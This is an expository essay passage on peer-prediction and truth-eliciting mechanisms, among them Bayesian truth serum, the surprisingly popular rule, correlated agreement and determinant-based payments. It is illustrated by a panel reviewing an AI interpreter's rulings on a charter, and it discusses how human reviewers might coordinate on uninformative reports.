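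The best-known application is a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), who asked psychologists about ten questionable research practices. Respondents said whether they had engaged in each one, how many of their peers had, and how many of those peers would admit it. The researchers told one group that a formula would reward truthful answers with larger donations to charity, and gave them a link to the *Science* paper. A control group answered the questions without being told this. Admissions were slightly higher in the group told about the formula. Lehmann points out that the researchers assumed in their third question that some respondents would lie, but under the theorem honesty is the best strategy only if everyone else is honest.

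Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested the method at scale in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, because it relies on large samples and earlier experiments had been small. They asked online workers to flip coins and roll dice, paid them more for reporting heads or high numbers, and offered a 50-cent bonus to the third of workers with the highest serum scores. Workers who received the serum instructions exaggerated less than the control group.

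Attitude questions have given less consistent results. Schoenegger first found that the serum changed people's answers to four out of seven philosophical questions, on topics such as torture and determinism. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), repeated the study as a registered report, meaning that a journal or review body accepted the plan before any data were collected. They assigned 706 people in the UK to one of four conditions: ordinary pay, the serum, a larger expected payment without the serum, or forecasting without the serum bonus. Compared with ordinary pay, the serum made no significant difference to any of the seven questions, though one fell just short of the threshold (p = 0.007006 against a required 0.007). Both studies used the same seven questions, although Lehmann suggests that different questions may explain why the results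 disagreed. A change in answers would not have shown that people had become more honest, because nobody knows their true opinions.

### The formula or the promise?

In most of these experiments, the researchers used the intimidation method, in which they promised participants that honesty would pay best but did not explain the scoring formula. If participants don't see their scores during the experiment, any effect must come from that promise or from the extra task of forecasting. Schoenegger and Verheyen found weak evidence that forecasting alone can change people's answers.

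In the coin-flip task, everyone knows that about half of all fair coins land on heads, and a person learns nothing about other people's flips from her own. If everyone reports honestly, half report heads, everyone forecasts that half will, and every score is zero. The serum therefore gives no one a reason to report her flip honestly, yet the workers who received the instructions lied less. Frank and colleagues also showed one group its scores during the task, but according to Lehmann, this added little to the effect of the instructions.

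To isolate the effect of the scoring, researchers have to let people learn from their scores without promising that honest answers score higher. Weaver and Prelec did this in one experiment, where participants saw their scores update after each item and claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. This suggests that people can learn to respond to the formula, but the experiment had only 27 participants. On current evidence, the promise probably accounts for most of the increase in honesty.

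A promise may be enough for a single survey, but a permanent panel would have many chances to discover that it is sometimes false. Zhou and colleagues used the serum to score experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices. Experts who expected oil prices in Australia to rise by 11–25%, or by more than 50%, would have received high positive scores, while an expert who expected a rise of 26–50% would have received a negative one. If honest reviewers regularly lost money this way, they would soon stop believing the promise.

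### Using forecasts to choose an answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose the "surprisingly popular" rule, which chooses the answer that receives more votes than people predicted. The truth serum pays people for their answers, but this rule only uses the answers and forecasts to decide which answer is correct.

Their standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they also expect most people to get it wrong. In one group, 33% said no, but people predicted on average that only 23% would, so the rule chose "no", the correct answer. The rule can also choose the majority answer. When the same group was asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina,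 which it is, 64% said yes, more than the predicted 59%, so the rule chose "yes".

Majority voting misses subtle departures on the charter panel, because only 45% of reviewers report a departure when a ruling is unfaithful. Those reviewers each forecast that 29% of the panel will report one, and the other 55% each forecast 15%, for an average of about 21%. "Departure" receives more than twice its expected share of votes, so the rule correctly chooses it. When a ruling is faithful, only 10% report a departure, and the average forecast is about 16% (0.1 × 29% + 0.9 × 15%). "Departure" is then less popular than expected, so the rule correctly chooses "faithful".

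This works because every reviewer knows that the share of departure reports will be 45% if the ruling is unfaithful and 10% if it is faithful. Each forecast is a weighted average of these two figures, so the average forecast lies between them. The actual share is therefore above the average forecast if the ruling is unfaithful and below it if the ruling is faithful. Prelec and colleagues prove the result for any question with two possible answers in a large group of ideal Bayesian respondents, provided that not everyone votes for the correct answer.

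Giving more weight to confident reviewers would not have helped. Those who find the departure are only 53% sure that the ruling is unfaithful, while those who miss it are 87% sure that it is faithful. If the association averages all their probabilities, it gets a 31% chance of a departure. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method can reliably find the correct answer from votes and confidence alone. They construct two questions to which two-thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence, but the correct answer is no to the first and yes to the second. The forecasts distinguish the two questions, because people expect 81% to say yes to the first and only 42% to the second.

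The rule is much less accurate with a small panel. With the figures above, it returns "departure" whenever more than 17% of reviewers report one, so a single report is enough on a panel of five. At least one of five reviewers will raise a false alarm on 41% of faithful rulings, so the rule would get about 34% of all rulings wrong, compared with 13% for a simple majority. With a hundred reviewers, it would wrongly reject only about 1% of faithful rulings and miss almost no unfaithful ones, while a majority vote would still miss most of the unfaithful ones.

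Even a large panel can make a mistake that nobody expects. Suppose 45% of reviewers used an annotated copy of the charter with a misprint, so they report a departure that does not exist. If their colleagues do not know about the misprint, the forecasts could be just as low as for a real departure, and the rule would select the wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule's answer is best only relative to the evidence people have, which can be misleading. A reviewer can also manipulate the result by giving a falsely low forecast for the answer she wants to win. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents by the truth serum.

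### How well the rule has worked

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions. Three groups of people judged statements about US state capitals, online workers answered trivia questions, dermatologists classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of modern artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for trivia.

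The art study shows how the rule can correct a shared bias. Since most artworks are cheap, people hesitate to call an unfamiliar work expensive. A typical professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the panel's majority vote was correct only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from half to about a quarter. Reviewers who know that most rulings are faithful could have a similar bias against reporting departures.

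The choice of questions probably helped the rule. The state capital statements all named the state's largest city, a well-known source of mistakes. For the trivia test, the researchers used pilot results to pick questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. Majorities presumably do better on most sets of questions, which leaves less room for improvement. Forecasts near 50% also limit the rule, because it then usually gives the same result as a majority vote. This was the case for 81% of the trivia questions and 22% of the others.

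Later results have been weaker. Lehmann reports that Wilkening and colleagues replicated the original findings but, in a test of their own, found no significant advantage over majority or confidence-weighted voting. In three studies by Rutchick and colleagues, the rule did little better than simpler methods, though the participants were barely better than chance, so there was little knowledge to extract. Radas and Prelec, however, found that the rule reduced errors in estimates of what people would pay for new gadgets.

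Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, point out that the rule is guaranteed to work only when there are two possible answers, and needs stronger assumptions when there are more. This matters for a charter clause, which can easily have three or four plausible readings. They instead ask people for probabilities, and ask at least as many people as there are possible answers to forecast the group's average probabilities. The method then calculates what the average would be if each answer were correct, and chooses the answer whose predicted average is closest to the actual average. In an experiment on forecasting the price ranges of digital collectibles, it outperformed both majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule.

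### Two camps that know each other

Prelec and colleagues list legal disputes among the rule's possible uses. But suppose the reviewers belong to two schools of interpretation. One, with 70% of the reviewers, reads "the accounts" narrowly and considers the ruling on drafts faithful. The other 30% read the term broadly and report a departure. The schools have argued about this for years, and everyone knows how large each is.

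Every reviewer therefore forecasts 70% and 30%, which are also the actual shares. Both answers have an information score of log 1, which is zero, and the forecasts are perfect, so the prediction scores are zero too. No answer is surprisingly popular, so the association learns nothing about which reading is correct. As with the coin flips, the payments give nobody a reason to be honest, because on a large panel a reviewer who gave the other answer would still score zero.

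If the shares change without anyone noticing, the rule does choose an answer, but for a bad reason. Suppose the association has recently recruited several reviewers from the smaller school, which now makes up 35% of the panel, while everyone still forecasts 30%. "Departure" is more popular than expected, so the rule chooses it, even though nobody has learned anything new about the charter.

In this case the proof fails because the shares would be the same whichever reading was correct. Chen and colleagues rule this out for their own method by assuming that different correct answers lead to different average beliefs. They also assume that most people's information is roughly independent once the correct answer is fixed, and warn that this is implausible when everyone relies on the same few news sources. A similar problem would arise if the reviewers had all learned the charter from the same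 few commentaries.

The same 70–30 split can also arise from a difference in knowledge. Suppose 30% of the reviewers have read the drafting history, which settles that "the accounts" includes drafts, so they report a departure. The other 70% have not read it and think there is a 60% chance that it supports the narrow reading, in which case everyone would call the ruling faithful. They therefore forecast that 12% of the panel will report a departure (0.4 × 30%). Those who have read the history forecast 30%, so the average forecast is about 17%. The actual share is 30%, so the rule correctly chooses "departure". The forecasts reveal a minority that has evidence the others lack, but they cannot settle a disagreement between two schools that already know each other's views.

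## Comparing reports across many cases

Under the Bayesian truth serum, reviewers give forecasts because a single question gives the organiser no other evidence of which answers people expect. If each reviewer judges several rulings, the reports provide that evidence. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses it to separate real agreement from agreement out of habit. Its scheme pays two people for agreeing on the same case and deducts an amount based on how often their answers to different cases match. Researchers call payment schemes that compare reports across cases multi-task mechanisms.

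Suppose a reviewer and her peer both judge ruling 1, she also judges ruling 2, and the peer also judges ruling 3. She gains a point if their reports on ruling 1 match, and loses a point if her report on ruling 2 matches the peer's report on ruling 3. Neither knows in advance which rulings will be used for which comparison.

With the panel's figures, two honest reviewers agree on the same ruling 77.2% of the time. On different rulings they agree only by coincidence, 65.7% of the time. Both report a departure in 4.8% of cases (0.22 × 0.22) and both report "faithful" in 60.8% (0.78 × 0.78). An honest reviewer therefore averages 0.772 − 0.657, or about 0.115 points. If the whole panel always says "faithful", all reports agree, on the same ruling and on different ones, so each score is 1 − 1 = 0. A reviewer who always says "faithful" without reading while her colleagues are honest also averages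 zero, because her reports match theirs equally often on the same ruling and on different ones.

This means each point can be worth much less and still motivate effort. Under Miller and colleagues' method, a point had to be worth about 2,000 euros to justify 50 euros' worth of reading. Here about 435 euros is enough, because a reviewer who skips the reading loses her whole expected score.

The association also no longer needs to know the prior. A reviewer gains by reporting a departure whenever she thinks her peer is more likely to report one on this ruling than on a ruling picked at random. She puts the chance for a random ruling at 22%, and the chance for this ruling at 48% if she has found a departure and 15% if she hasn't. Even the reviewer who believed that only 5% of rulings are unfaithful, and who hid her findings under Miller and colleagues' method, now reports them, because when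 she finds a departure she puts the chance at 26% for this ruling and 13% for a random one.

If q is the share of unfaithful rulings, h the chance of detecting a departure and f the chance of a false alarm, an honest reviewer's expected score is

2q(1 − q)(h − f)².

The score therefore falls as the AI interpreter improves. If only 1% of rulings were unfaithful, the score would be 0.007, and a point would have to be worth about 7,000 euros.

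Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score. They assume two possible answers and reviewers who, when they make an effort, are right at least half the time. This guarantee is close to what Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues call "strongly truthful" in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). A mechanism is strongly truthful if two people score higher by both reporting honestly than by using any other pair of strategies, except that they may score the same if both swap the labels in the same way. For example, the scores would not change if the whole panel said "departure" for "faithful" and vice versa.

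Saying "faithful" without reading is still an equilibrium, since a reviewer whose colleagues do not read earns nothing by reading. At 1,000 euros a point, a reviewer gains by reading only if she expects at least 43% of her colleagues to read. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's remedy, each ruling has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted reviewer who always works honestly and is right more than half the time, which makes honest effort essentially the only equilibrium. The association does not need to know who the trusted reviewers are, but the rarer they are, the more it must pay per point.

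### More than two answers

Suppose the association asks reviewers to grade each departure as minor or serious, and they often disagree on the grade. Both say "minor" on 3.0% of rulings, both say "serious" on 3.2%, and on 4.4% one says "minor" and the other "serious". The other figures stay as before. Honest reviewers now average 0.095 points, because the mechanism treats "minor" against "serious" the same as any other disagreement. If they all agreed to call every departure serious, their average would return to 0.115, so the scheme would reward them for dropping the distinction the association asked for.

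Shnayder and colleagues avoid this by changing what counts as a match. For each pair of answers i and j, they calculate

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

where P(i, j) is the chance that two honest reviewers give these answers on the same ruling, and P(i)P(j) is the chance that they give them on different rulings. Their correlated agreement mechanism counts a pair as a match if Δ is positive. "Minor" and "serious" now match, because they occur together more often than coincidence would produce. The rest of the calculation is the same, with matches on different rulings deducted from matches on the same one.

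An honest reviewer's expected score is the sum of the positive values of Δ. Any other strategy changes only which values are in the sum, so it can remove positive values or add negative ones but can't raise the total. A reviewer who ignores her signal has an expected score of zero, because each row of Δ sums to zero.

With the three grades, honest reviewers average 0.115, and so do reviewers who call every departure serious. The mechanism is therefore not strongly truthful here, but it is informed truthful, meaning that no pair of strategies scores higher than honesty and any pair in which someone ignores her signal scores lower. Shnayder and colleagues consider this enough in practice, since someone who has already done the reading has no reason to misreport what she found. But the mechanism would not help the association distinguish serious departures from lesser ones.

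Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on large online courses gave one another's work on 104 questions. Plain agreement is strongly truthful only if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely from a peer. That held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with more. Correlated agreement was strongly truthful, apart from certain relabellings, for roughly half of all the questions. The researchers also constructed cases with three possible answers in which no scheme of this type can be strongly truthful, even if the organiser knows every probability.

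Correlated agreement works with two reviewers and three rulings if the association knows which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance. Otherwise it must estimate these pairs from the reports, using one half of the rulings to set the rule for scoring the other half. The number of rulings needed for a given precision then grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, and the guarantee is only approximate.

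### Honesty as the best reply to any peer

Both of these mechanisms make an assumption about how the peer reports. If her peer swapped the labels, an honest reviewer would average −0.115 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme and would do better to swap hers too. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) removes this assumption by basing the payment on the determinant of a matrix.

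The association puts the four possible pairs of reports in a two-by-two table U. With honest reviewers, the entries are 0.106 (both report a departure), 0.114 and 0.114 (only one does) and 0.666 (neither does). The determinant is the product of the two agreeing entries minus the product of the two disagreeing ones:

det U = 0.106 × 0.666 − 0.114 × 0.114 = 0.0576.

The expected payment is proportional to its square, about 0.0033. If reports are unrelated, the determinant is zero.

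Suppose a reviewer reports a departure with probability a when she has found one and with probability b when she has not. Her strategy multiplies the determinant by a − b, and therefore the payment by (a − b)². If she is honest, a = 1 and b = 0, so the payment is unchanged. Hiding half her findings cuts it to a quarter, and always saying "faithful" cuts it to zero. The peer's strategy multiplies the payment by a similar factor, which is never negative and which the reviewer cannot influence. So no strategy pays her more than honesty, whatever the peer does, though swapping the labels pays equally well because its factor is (−1)².

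A mechanism with this property is dominantly truthful. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) also requires honesty to be strictly better than ignoring one's signal when the others are honest. Without this condition, paying everyone a flat fee would qualify. The guarantee covers honesty but not effort, because comparing someone's reports with those of their peers can't reward them for reading if none of the peers reads.

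The association cannot observe U, only a limited number of reports. Kong therefore divides the rulings into two groups, counts the pairs of reports in each, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. The average payment is then exactly proportional to the square of det U, and the association doesn't have to estimate any probabilities first. Each group needs at least as many rulings as there are possible answers, so a question with C answers needs at least 2C rulings, or four for a yes-or-no question.

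Four rulings are enough for the theorem, but they make the payment very erratic. With the panel's figures, two honest reviewers would gain a point 2.1% of the time, lose one 0.7% of the time and otherwise get nothing. To justify 200 euros' worth of reading, a point would have to be worth about 15,000 euros.

| Mechanism | Guarantee | Rulings needed | What the association must know |
|---|---|---|---|
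| Same-case minus different-case agreement | Strongly truthful, for two answers | 3 | Reviewers do better than chance |
| Correlated agreement | Informed truthful | 3, or many if it has to learn the pattern | Which answers go together |
| Determinant-based | Dominantly and informed truthful | Twice the number of answers | Nothing about the probabilities |

All three assume that the rulings look alike before anyone reads them. Kong also assumes that each reviewer applies the same strategy to every ruling. Dasgupta and Ghosh's result allows reviewers to vary their strategies, and Shnayder and colleagues show that this variation does not change the expected score if the rulings come in random order. But random order does not make disputes about different subjects, such as accounts and elections, look alike.

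### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) give a common explanation for these results in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. They propose paying each person the mutual information between her report and a peer's, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. Misreporting cannot raise this quantity, a result known as the data processing inequality.

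Kong and Schoenebeck measure mutual information as the distance between two tables. One lists the actual chance of each pair of reports, and the other lists what the chance would be if the reports were unrelated. For the panel, both reviewers report a departure with probability 0.106, compared with 0.048 if their reports were unrelated, a gap of about +0.058. The gap is also +0.058 when both say "faithful", and −0.058 for each of the two disagreements. The distance is the sum of the four gaps, ignoring their signs, which is 0.230. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment to honest reviewers is half of this distance, 0.115.

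A reviewer who hides half of the departures she finds moves half of the "departure" row of each table into the "faithful" row. This also moves half of the +0.058 gap for two reported departures into a cell with a gap of −0.058, leaving −0.029 there. The same happens in the other column, so all four gaps halve and her expected payment falls to 0.058. Other misreporting strategies would move different amounts, but combining gaps can only reduce their total size or leave it unchanged.

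The same argument works for other measures of distance. On Claude Shannon's standard measure, an honest report carries 0.072 bits of information about the peer's report, and hiding half the departures reduces this to 0.030. Kong and Schoenebeck show that a family of such measures makes honesty the best strategy whatever the others do. With these measures, one person's misreporting also never raises anyone else's expected payment. Kong and Schoenebeck fit Miller and colleagues' method and the Bayesian truth serum into the same framework, because the improvement in a forecast's expected logarithmic score equals the amount of information that led to it.

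These mechanisms assume an infinite number of questions. An organiser with only a fixed number of questions cannot estimate Shannon mutual information without bias, and a biased payment could reward misreporting. Kong's determinant-based measure avoids this problem.

### Information about one another

The data processing inequality applies to what a reviewer does to her own signal, but it doesn't restrict what the signal is about. Two reviewers' reports can therefore contain a lot of information about each other even if they contain none about the charter.

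Suppose all reviewers rely on the same published commentary and honestly report the rulings they reach. They make each kind of error exactly as often as when they read independently, but they now agree on every ruling. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme therefore gives them 1 − 0.657 = 0.343 points, three times as much as before, and the determinant-based payment is almost nine times its earlier value. A reviewer who instead ignored the commentary and read the charter just as accurately would still get 0.115 points.

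Everyone who followed the commentary would still earn 0.343 if its verdicts had nothing to do with what the charter requires, as long as they produced departure reports on 22% of rulings. Reviewers would raise their scores in the same way if they reported any easily observed feature of the rulings instead of reading them.

The panel as a whole also learns less from the commentary than from independent reading, because a second report based on the same source adds no new information. The payment is therefore highest when the second report is least useful to the association.

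### What a few cases can support

If the association has only a few dozen rulings a year, Dasgupta and Ghosh's score will be noisy. Even if the association compared every possible pair of rulings to reduce the noise, two honest reviewers would need about 50 rulings in common before their expected score was two standard errors above zero. With fewer, the score may still give reviewers the right incentive on average, but luck will largely decide who earns most.

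Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, study when a mechanism can make honesty strictly the best choice. For mechanisms that score each report separately, they find a geometric condition. With two possible answers, there must be a cut-off between a reviewer's estimate of the chance that her peer reports a departure when she has found one herself, and her estimate when she has found none. The cut-off may depend on how often peers report departures in general, if the organiser can build it from the other cases available. Extra cases therefore help by letting the cut-off adjust to that general rate, as it does in Dasgupta and Ghosh's method. Miller and colleagues' method used a fixed cut-off of 31%, halfway between its two forecasts, which was too high for the reviewer who trusted the AI interpreter most.

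Zheng and colleagues show that for any mechanism to make honesty strictly the best strategy, the organiser must know enough to identify each of a person's answers from the pattern of reports. For the charter, it is enough to know that honest reviewers agree more often than they would by chance. An organiser who knows nothing cannot meet the condition, however many cases there are.

Suppose a clause has three plausible readings, and the association wants to know only how likely each reviewer thinks the first one is. Suppose also that it has two reviewers with independent errors, scores each report separately, and is uncertain about the underlying probabilities. It then cannot give the reviewers a strict incentive to answer honestly if it asks only about the first reading. It has to ask for the probabilities of all three.

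Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proves that the minimum number of cases is 2C for questions with C possible answers, if unrelated reports must earn nothing on average and misreporting must never be profitable under any pattern of correlation. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme needs only three cases because it assumes that reviewers do better than chance. For yes-or-no questions, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, prove that no scheme meets Kong's requirements with three cases or fewer. With four or five cases, payments must be based on the squared determinant, and only their scale can vary. With six, other payment rules become possible.

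Aznag and colleagues also derive the way to calculate the determinant-based payment that makes it vary least for any fixed number of yes-or-no cases. The average payment for honest work would stay the same. If the number of cases can vary, another of their designs needs fewer than three on average, but some reviewers may have to judge many more, which a panel with a fixed supply of rulings cannot guarantee to provide.

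Kong's results also restrict how the association designs its questions. If a legal expert grades rulings from one to five and a lay reviewer says only yes or no, no mechanism that meets the requirements with a fixed number of cases can pay the expert anything on average, so everyone needs the same number of options. Adding an "unclear" option can also cause trouble if there are only two kinds of ruling and reviewers' errors are independent. A reviewer who says "unclear" then has expectations about her peer that are a mix of those held by reviewers who choose the other options, so the determinant is zero and honest reviewers earn nothing.

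Kong's 2019 theorem assumed that a reviewer decides how to report each ruling separately. But a reviewer with a small batch of, say, four rulings might prefer to report exactly one departure, whatever she finds. Kong's 2026 paper cites a result by Frongillo, also from 2026, that honesty is still a best reply under the determinant mechanism when a reviewer can coordinate her reports across rulings in this way, as long as her peers do not.

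### Bonuses, dismissals and rankings

The guarantees so far concern average scores, but an association is more likely to pay a bonus for scores above some threshold, or to dismiss reviewers who score badly. A reviewer may then care more about avoiding a low score than about her average.

Suppose it applies correlated agreement to batches of two rulings and dismisses anyone with a negative score. A reviewer who marks both rulings "faithful" always scores zero, because each match with her peer on the same ruling is canceled by a match across different rulings. An honest reviewer with an honest peer usually scores zero or more, but 2.6% of the time each finds a departure only in the ruling the other considers faithful, and she scores below zero. Marking both rulings "faithful" therefore avoids the risk of dismissal, even though honest reporting has a higher average score.

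*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* therefore proposes a stronger guarantee. For each possible score, if peers are honest, an honest reviewer must be at least as likely to get that score or higher as a reviewer using any other strategy. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores, however much she values the difference. No existing mechanism provides this guarantee without strong assumptions, according to the paper. Under the peer truth serum, for example, a reviewer who always reports a departure gets the highest score on 22% of rulings, while an honest reviewer gets it on 10.6%.

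The lottery tickets that Miller and colleagues proposed for risk-averse reviewers also provide the stronger guarantee. But a lottery adds so much luck that its result is a poor measure of how hard anyone worked. Holding a separate lottery for each batch of cases partly fixes this, though a panel with few cases cannot make many batches.

For yes-or-no questions, the paper suggests enforced agreement instead. The association fixes in advance how many of each reviewer's reports count as departures, say 22 in 100. If she reports only 15, it picks seven of her "faithful" reports at random and changes them to departures before comparing her reports with a peer's. She no longer gains by overusing the common answer, because the association randomly changes the extra ones. In the paper's experiments, this preserved the link between effort and score better than the other methods with the same guarantee.

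*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar guarantee by asking for rankings. Each reviewer would rank a batch of rulings from most to least faithful and earn points for every pair that a peer puts in the same order. Plain agreement works here even though it failed for yes-or-no reports. Suppose a reviewer has found a departure in ruling A but none in ruling B. She thinks her peer is slightly more likely than not to consider A faithful. But there is a 41% chance that the peer has found a departure only in A and an 8% chance that the peer has found one only in B, so she does best to rank A lower.

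The method needs no estimates of how often reviewers report departures, which suits a small panel. It assumes that the rulings look alike before review and that each reviewer is more likely to put two rulings in the right order than in the wrong one. Reviewers could still coordinate by ranking the rulings by case number, and the guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward overall does not cover such arrangements. A ranking also gives only relative judgments. Even if every ruling in a batch is faithful, one still comes last, so the association would need another way to decide where in the ranking the departures begin.

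### Imitating a score against the truth

All these payments reward a relationship between reports. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) aim for a payment closer to the meteorologist's. Each reviewer states the probability that a ruling is unfaithful, and the association scores her against a peer's verdict after correcting for the peer's errors.

Let S(departure) be the score that her forecast would earn under the quadratic rule if the ruling were known to be unfaithful, and S(faithful) the score if it were known to be faithful. With the panel's error rates, the association pays her

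- 1.5 × S(departure) − 0.5 × S(faithful) if the peer reports a departure
- 1.17 × S(faithful) − 0.17 × S(departure) if the peer reports "faithful".

Suppose she states 64%. Under the quadratic rule, this scores 0.87 if the ruling is unfaithful and 0.59 if it is faithful, so she receives 1.01 if the peer reports a departure and 0.54 otherwise. If the ruling is unfaithful, the peer reports a departure 70% of the time, and her average payment is 0.7 × 1.01 + 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.87. If it is faithful, the average is 0.1 × 1.01 + 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.59. Her average payment in each case is therefore the same as if she had been scored against the true answer.

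This gives her a reason to be accurate as well as honest, and lets the association compare reviewers by accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts with known outcomes, and found that it reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than other mechanisms that don't use the outcomes.

The weights in the formula depend on the peer's error rates, which the association has to estimate from the reports. To do this, it needs many similar rulings, enough reviewers, and errors that are independent given the true answer. It must also know whether most rulings are faithful. Otherwise it could not distinguish competent reviewers when 80% of rulings are faithful from reviewers who are usually wrong when 20% are faithful, because both would produce the same reports.

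Independence is the hardest assumption for a legal panel to satisfy. If all the reviewers followed the same commentary, their reports would always match, the association would estimate their error rates at zero, and the method would score every forecast as if the commentary were the truth.

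## When everyone can profit by reporting nothing

Every scheme described so far pays reviewers for some relationship between their reports, so reviewers might try to produce that relationship without reading anything. This is the coordination objection to peer prediction, and it has four premises:

1. A reviewer's score depends only on the reports.
2. A pattern of reports can be stable even if it has nothing to do with the rulings.
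3. Some of these patterns pay at least as well as honesty.
4. Reviewers can find them.

A pattern is stable if no reviewer can gain by being the only one to abandon it. A stable pattern that carries no information about the cases is called an uninformative equilibrium. If all four premises are true, the association could spend its whole budget and learn nothing about the charter.

The premise about stability is the hardest to deny. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that if nobody else's reports depend on what they find, a reviewer has no reason to base hers on what she finds. Reading the ruling would not help her predict her colleagues' answers. Supporters of peer prediction therefore mostly dispute the other premises. The association could have someone it trusts review a few rulings, so that scores depend on more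 than the panel's own reports. It could use a multi-task mechanism, under which honesty earns a higher score than giving the same answer every time. Or it could hope that reviewers settle on honesty because each expects it of the others.

### Constant answers, swapped labels and cheap signals

Whether a multi-task mechanism is enough depends on how the reviewers coordinate. They could all say "faithful" every time, or swap the labels so that "departure" means they found nothing wrong. They could also all base their reports on the same easily observed feature of the ruling instead of examining it carefully. For example, suppose half of all rulings are longer than two pages, and length has nothing to do with faithfulness. The reviewers could report a departure in every long ruling and call every short one faithful.

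| What the whole panel does | Output agreement | Same-case minus different-case agreement | Squared determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 0.772 | 0.115 | 0.0033 |
| Always says "faithful" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads, then swaps the labels | 0.772 | 0.115 | 0.0033 |
| Reports the length | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

The multi-task mechanisms make constant answers unprofitable. Swapping the labels still earns as much as honest reporting, but it takes just as much reading, so reviewers have little reason to do it. The swapped reports also contain all the original information, and the association could detect the swap by comparing the reports with a few rulings it was sure about.

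Reporting the length is a much more serious problem. The reviewers always agree about the same ruling and agree about different rulings half the time, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, over four times what honest examination earns. The determinant-based payment rises 19-fold. Deducting points for agreement across cases discourages habitual answers, but it doesn't prevent this strategy because length varies from ruling to ruling, just as real findings would.

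A reviewer who reads while all her colleagues judge by length scores zero on average, because her findings are unrelated to their reports. Even if reading took no effort, she would do better by joining them once she expected 19% of the panel to judge by length. If reading takes 50 euros' worth of her time and a point is worth 1,000 euros, 11% is enough. Reviewers can also do this unintentionally. Frongillo and colleagues note that the category or difficulty of a task can influence the judgment of well-meaning participants too.

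A better formula cannot rule this out. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown consider schemes that require no advance knowledge of how signals arise. They prove that for any such scheme, there are situations in which everyone is better off reporting a signal that takes little effort to observe than examining the cases honestly. Suppose a scheme can elicit two kinds of signal and pays at least as much for the first as for the second. The first could be the length of the ruling, while the second takes an hour's reading. Payments depend only on the reports, so they stay the same whatever the signals are, but reviewers save an hour by choosing the first.

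The theorem does not show that a profitable low-effort signal exists in every case, and an organiser with some knowledge can rule out a few such signals. If the association knows that honest reviewers report departures in about 22% of rulings, it will suspect a panel that reports 50%. But the reviewers could instead choose a feature that occurs in 22% of rulings, and they would still score 0.343.

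### Degrees of doubt

Frongillo and colleagues' model of graded impressions gives another reason to prefer multi-task mechanisms when constant answers are a concern. Under output agreement, the announced cut-off between answers drifts until everyone gives the same answer. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, if impressions follow a bell curve, even a panel that starts out giving almost the same answer every time moves back towards informative reports.

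The drift can stop far from the cut-off the association wants. Suppose it wants reviewers to report only the most doubtful fifth of rulings as departures, and that half of the variation in their impressions is shared and the rest is individual. A reviewer whose doubts fall just short of the cut-off sees a 31% chance that her peer will report the ruling, compared with 20% for a ruling picked at random, so she gains by reporting it. As others near the line do the same, the cut-off falls until the panel reports half of all rulings as departures.

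The determinant-based payment and Witkowski and Parkes's method of shifting a colleague's forecast lead to the same cut-off. All of these mechanisms have truthful equilibria when each person receives a yes-or-no signal. But when people must turn a degree of doubt into a yes or no, following the association's instructions is an equilibrium only if the association's cut-off happens to match the one the mechanism leads to.

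The problem is smaller if the cases fall into distinct groups. With three well-separated groups, Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme has two stable cut-offs, one in each gap. Hard legal questions probably don't separate so cleanly. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer grades and merging them afterwards. In the example above, with four grades and a version of correlated agreement that counts neighbouring grades as matches, the association could set its cut-off at the top 30%, 50% or 70% of rulings, but it still could not single out the most doubtful fifth.

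### Is honesty the natural focal point?

A focal point is an option that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Miller and colleagues argued that honesty would probably be focal, since participants have few chances to communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that when teams of forecasters predict one another's answers, the most accurate answer is the stable one if they all expect the others to aim for accuracy.

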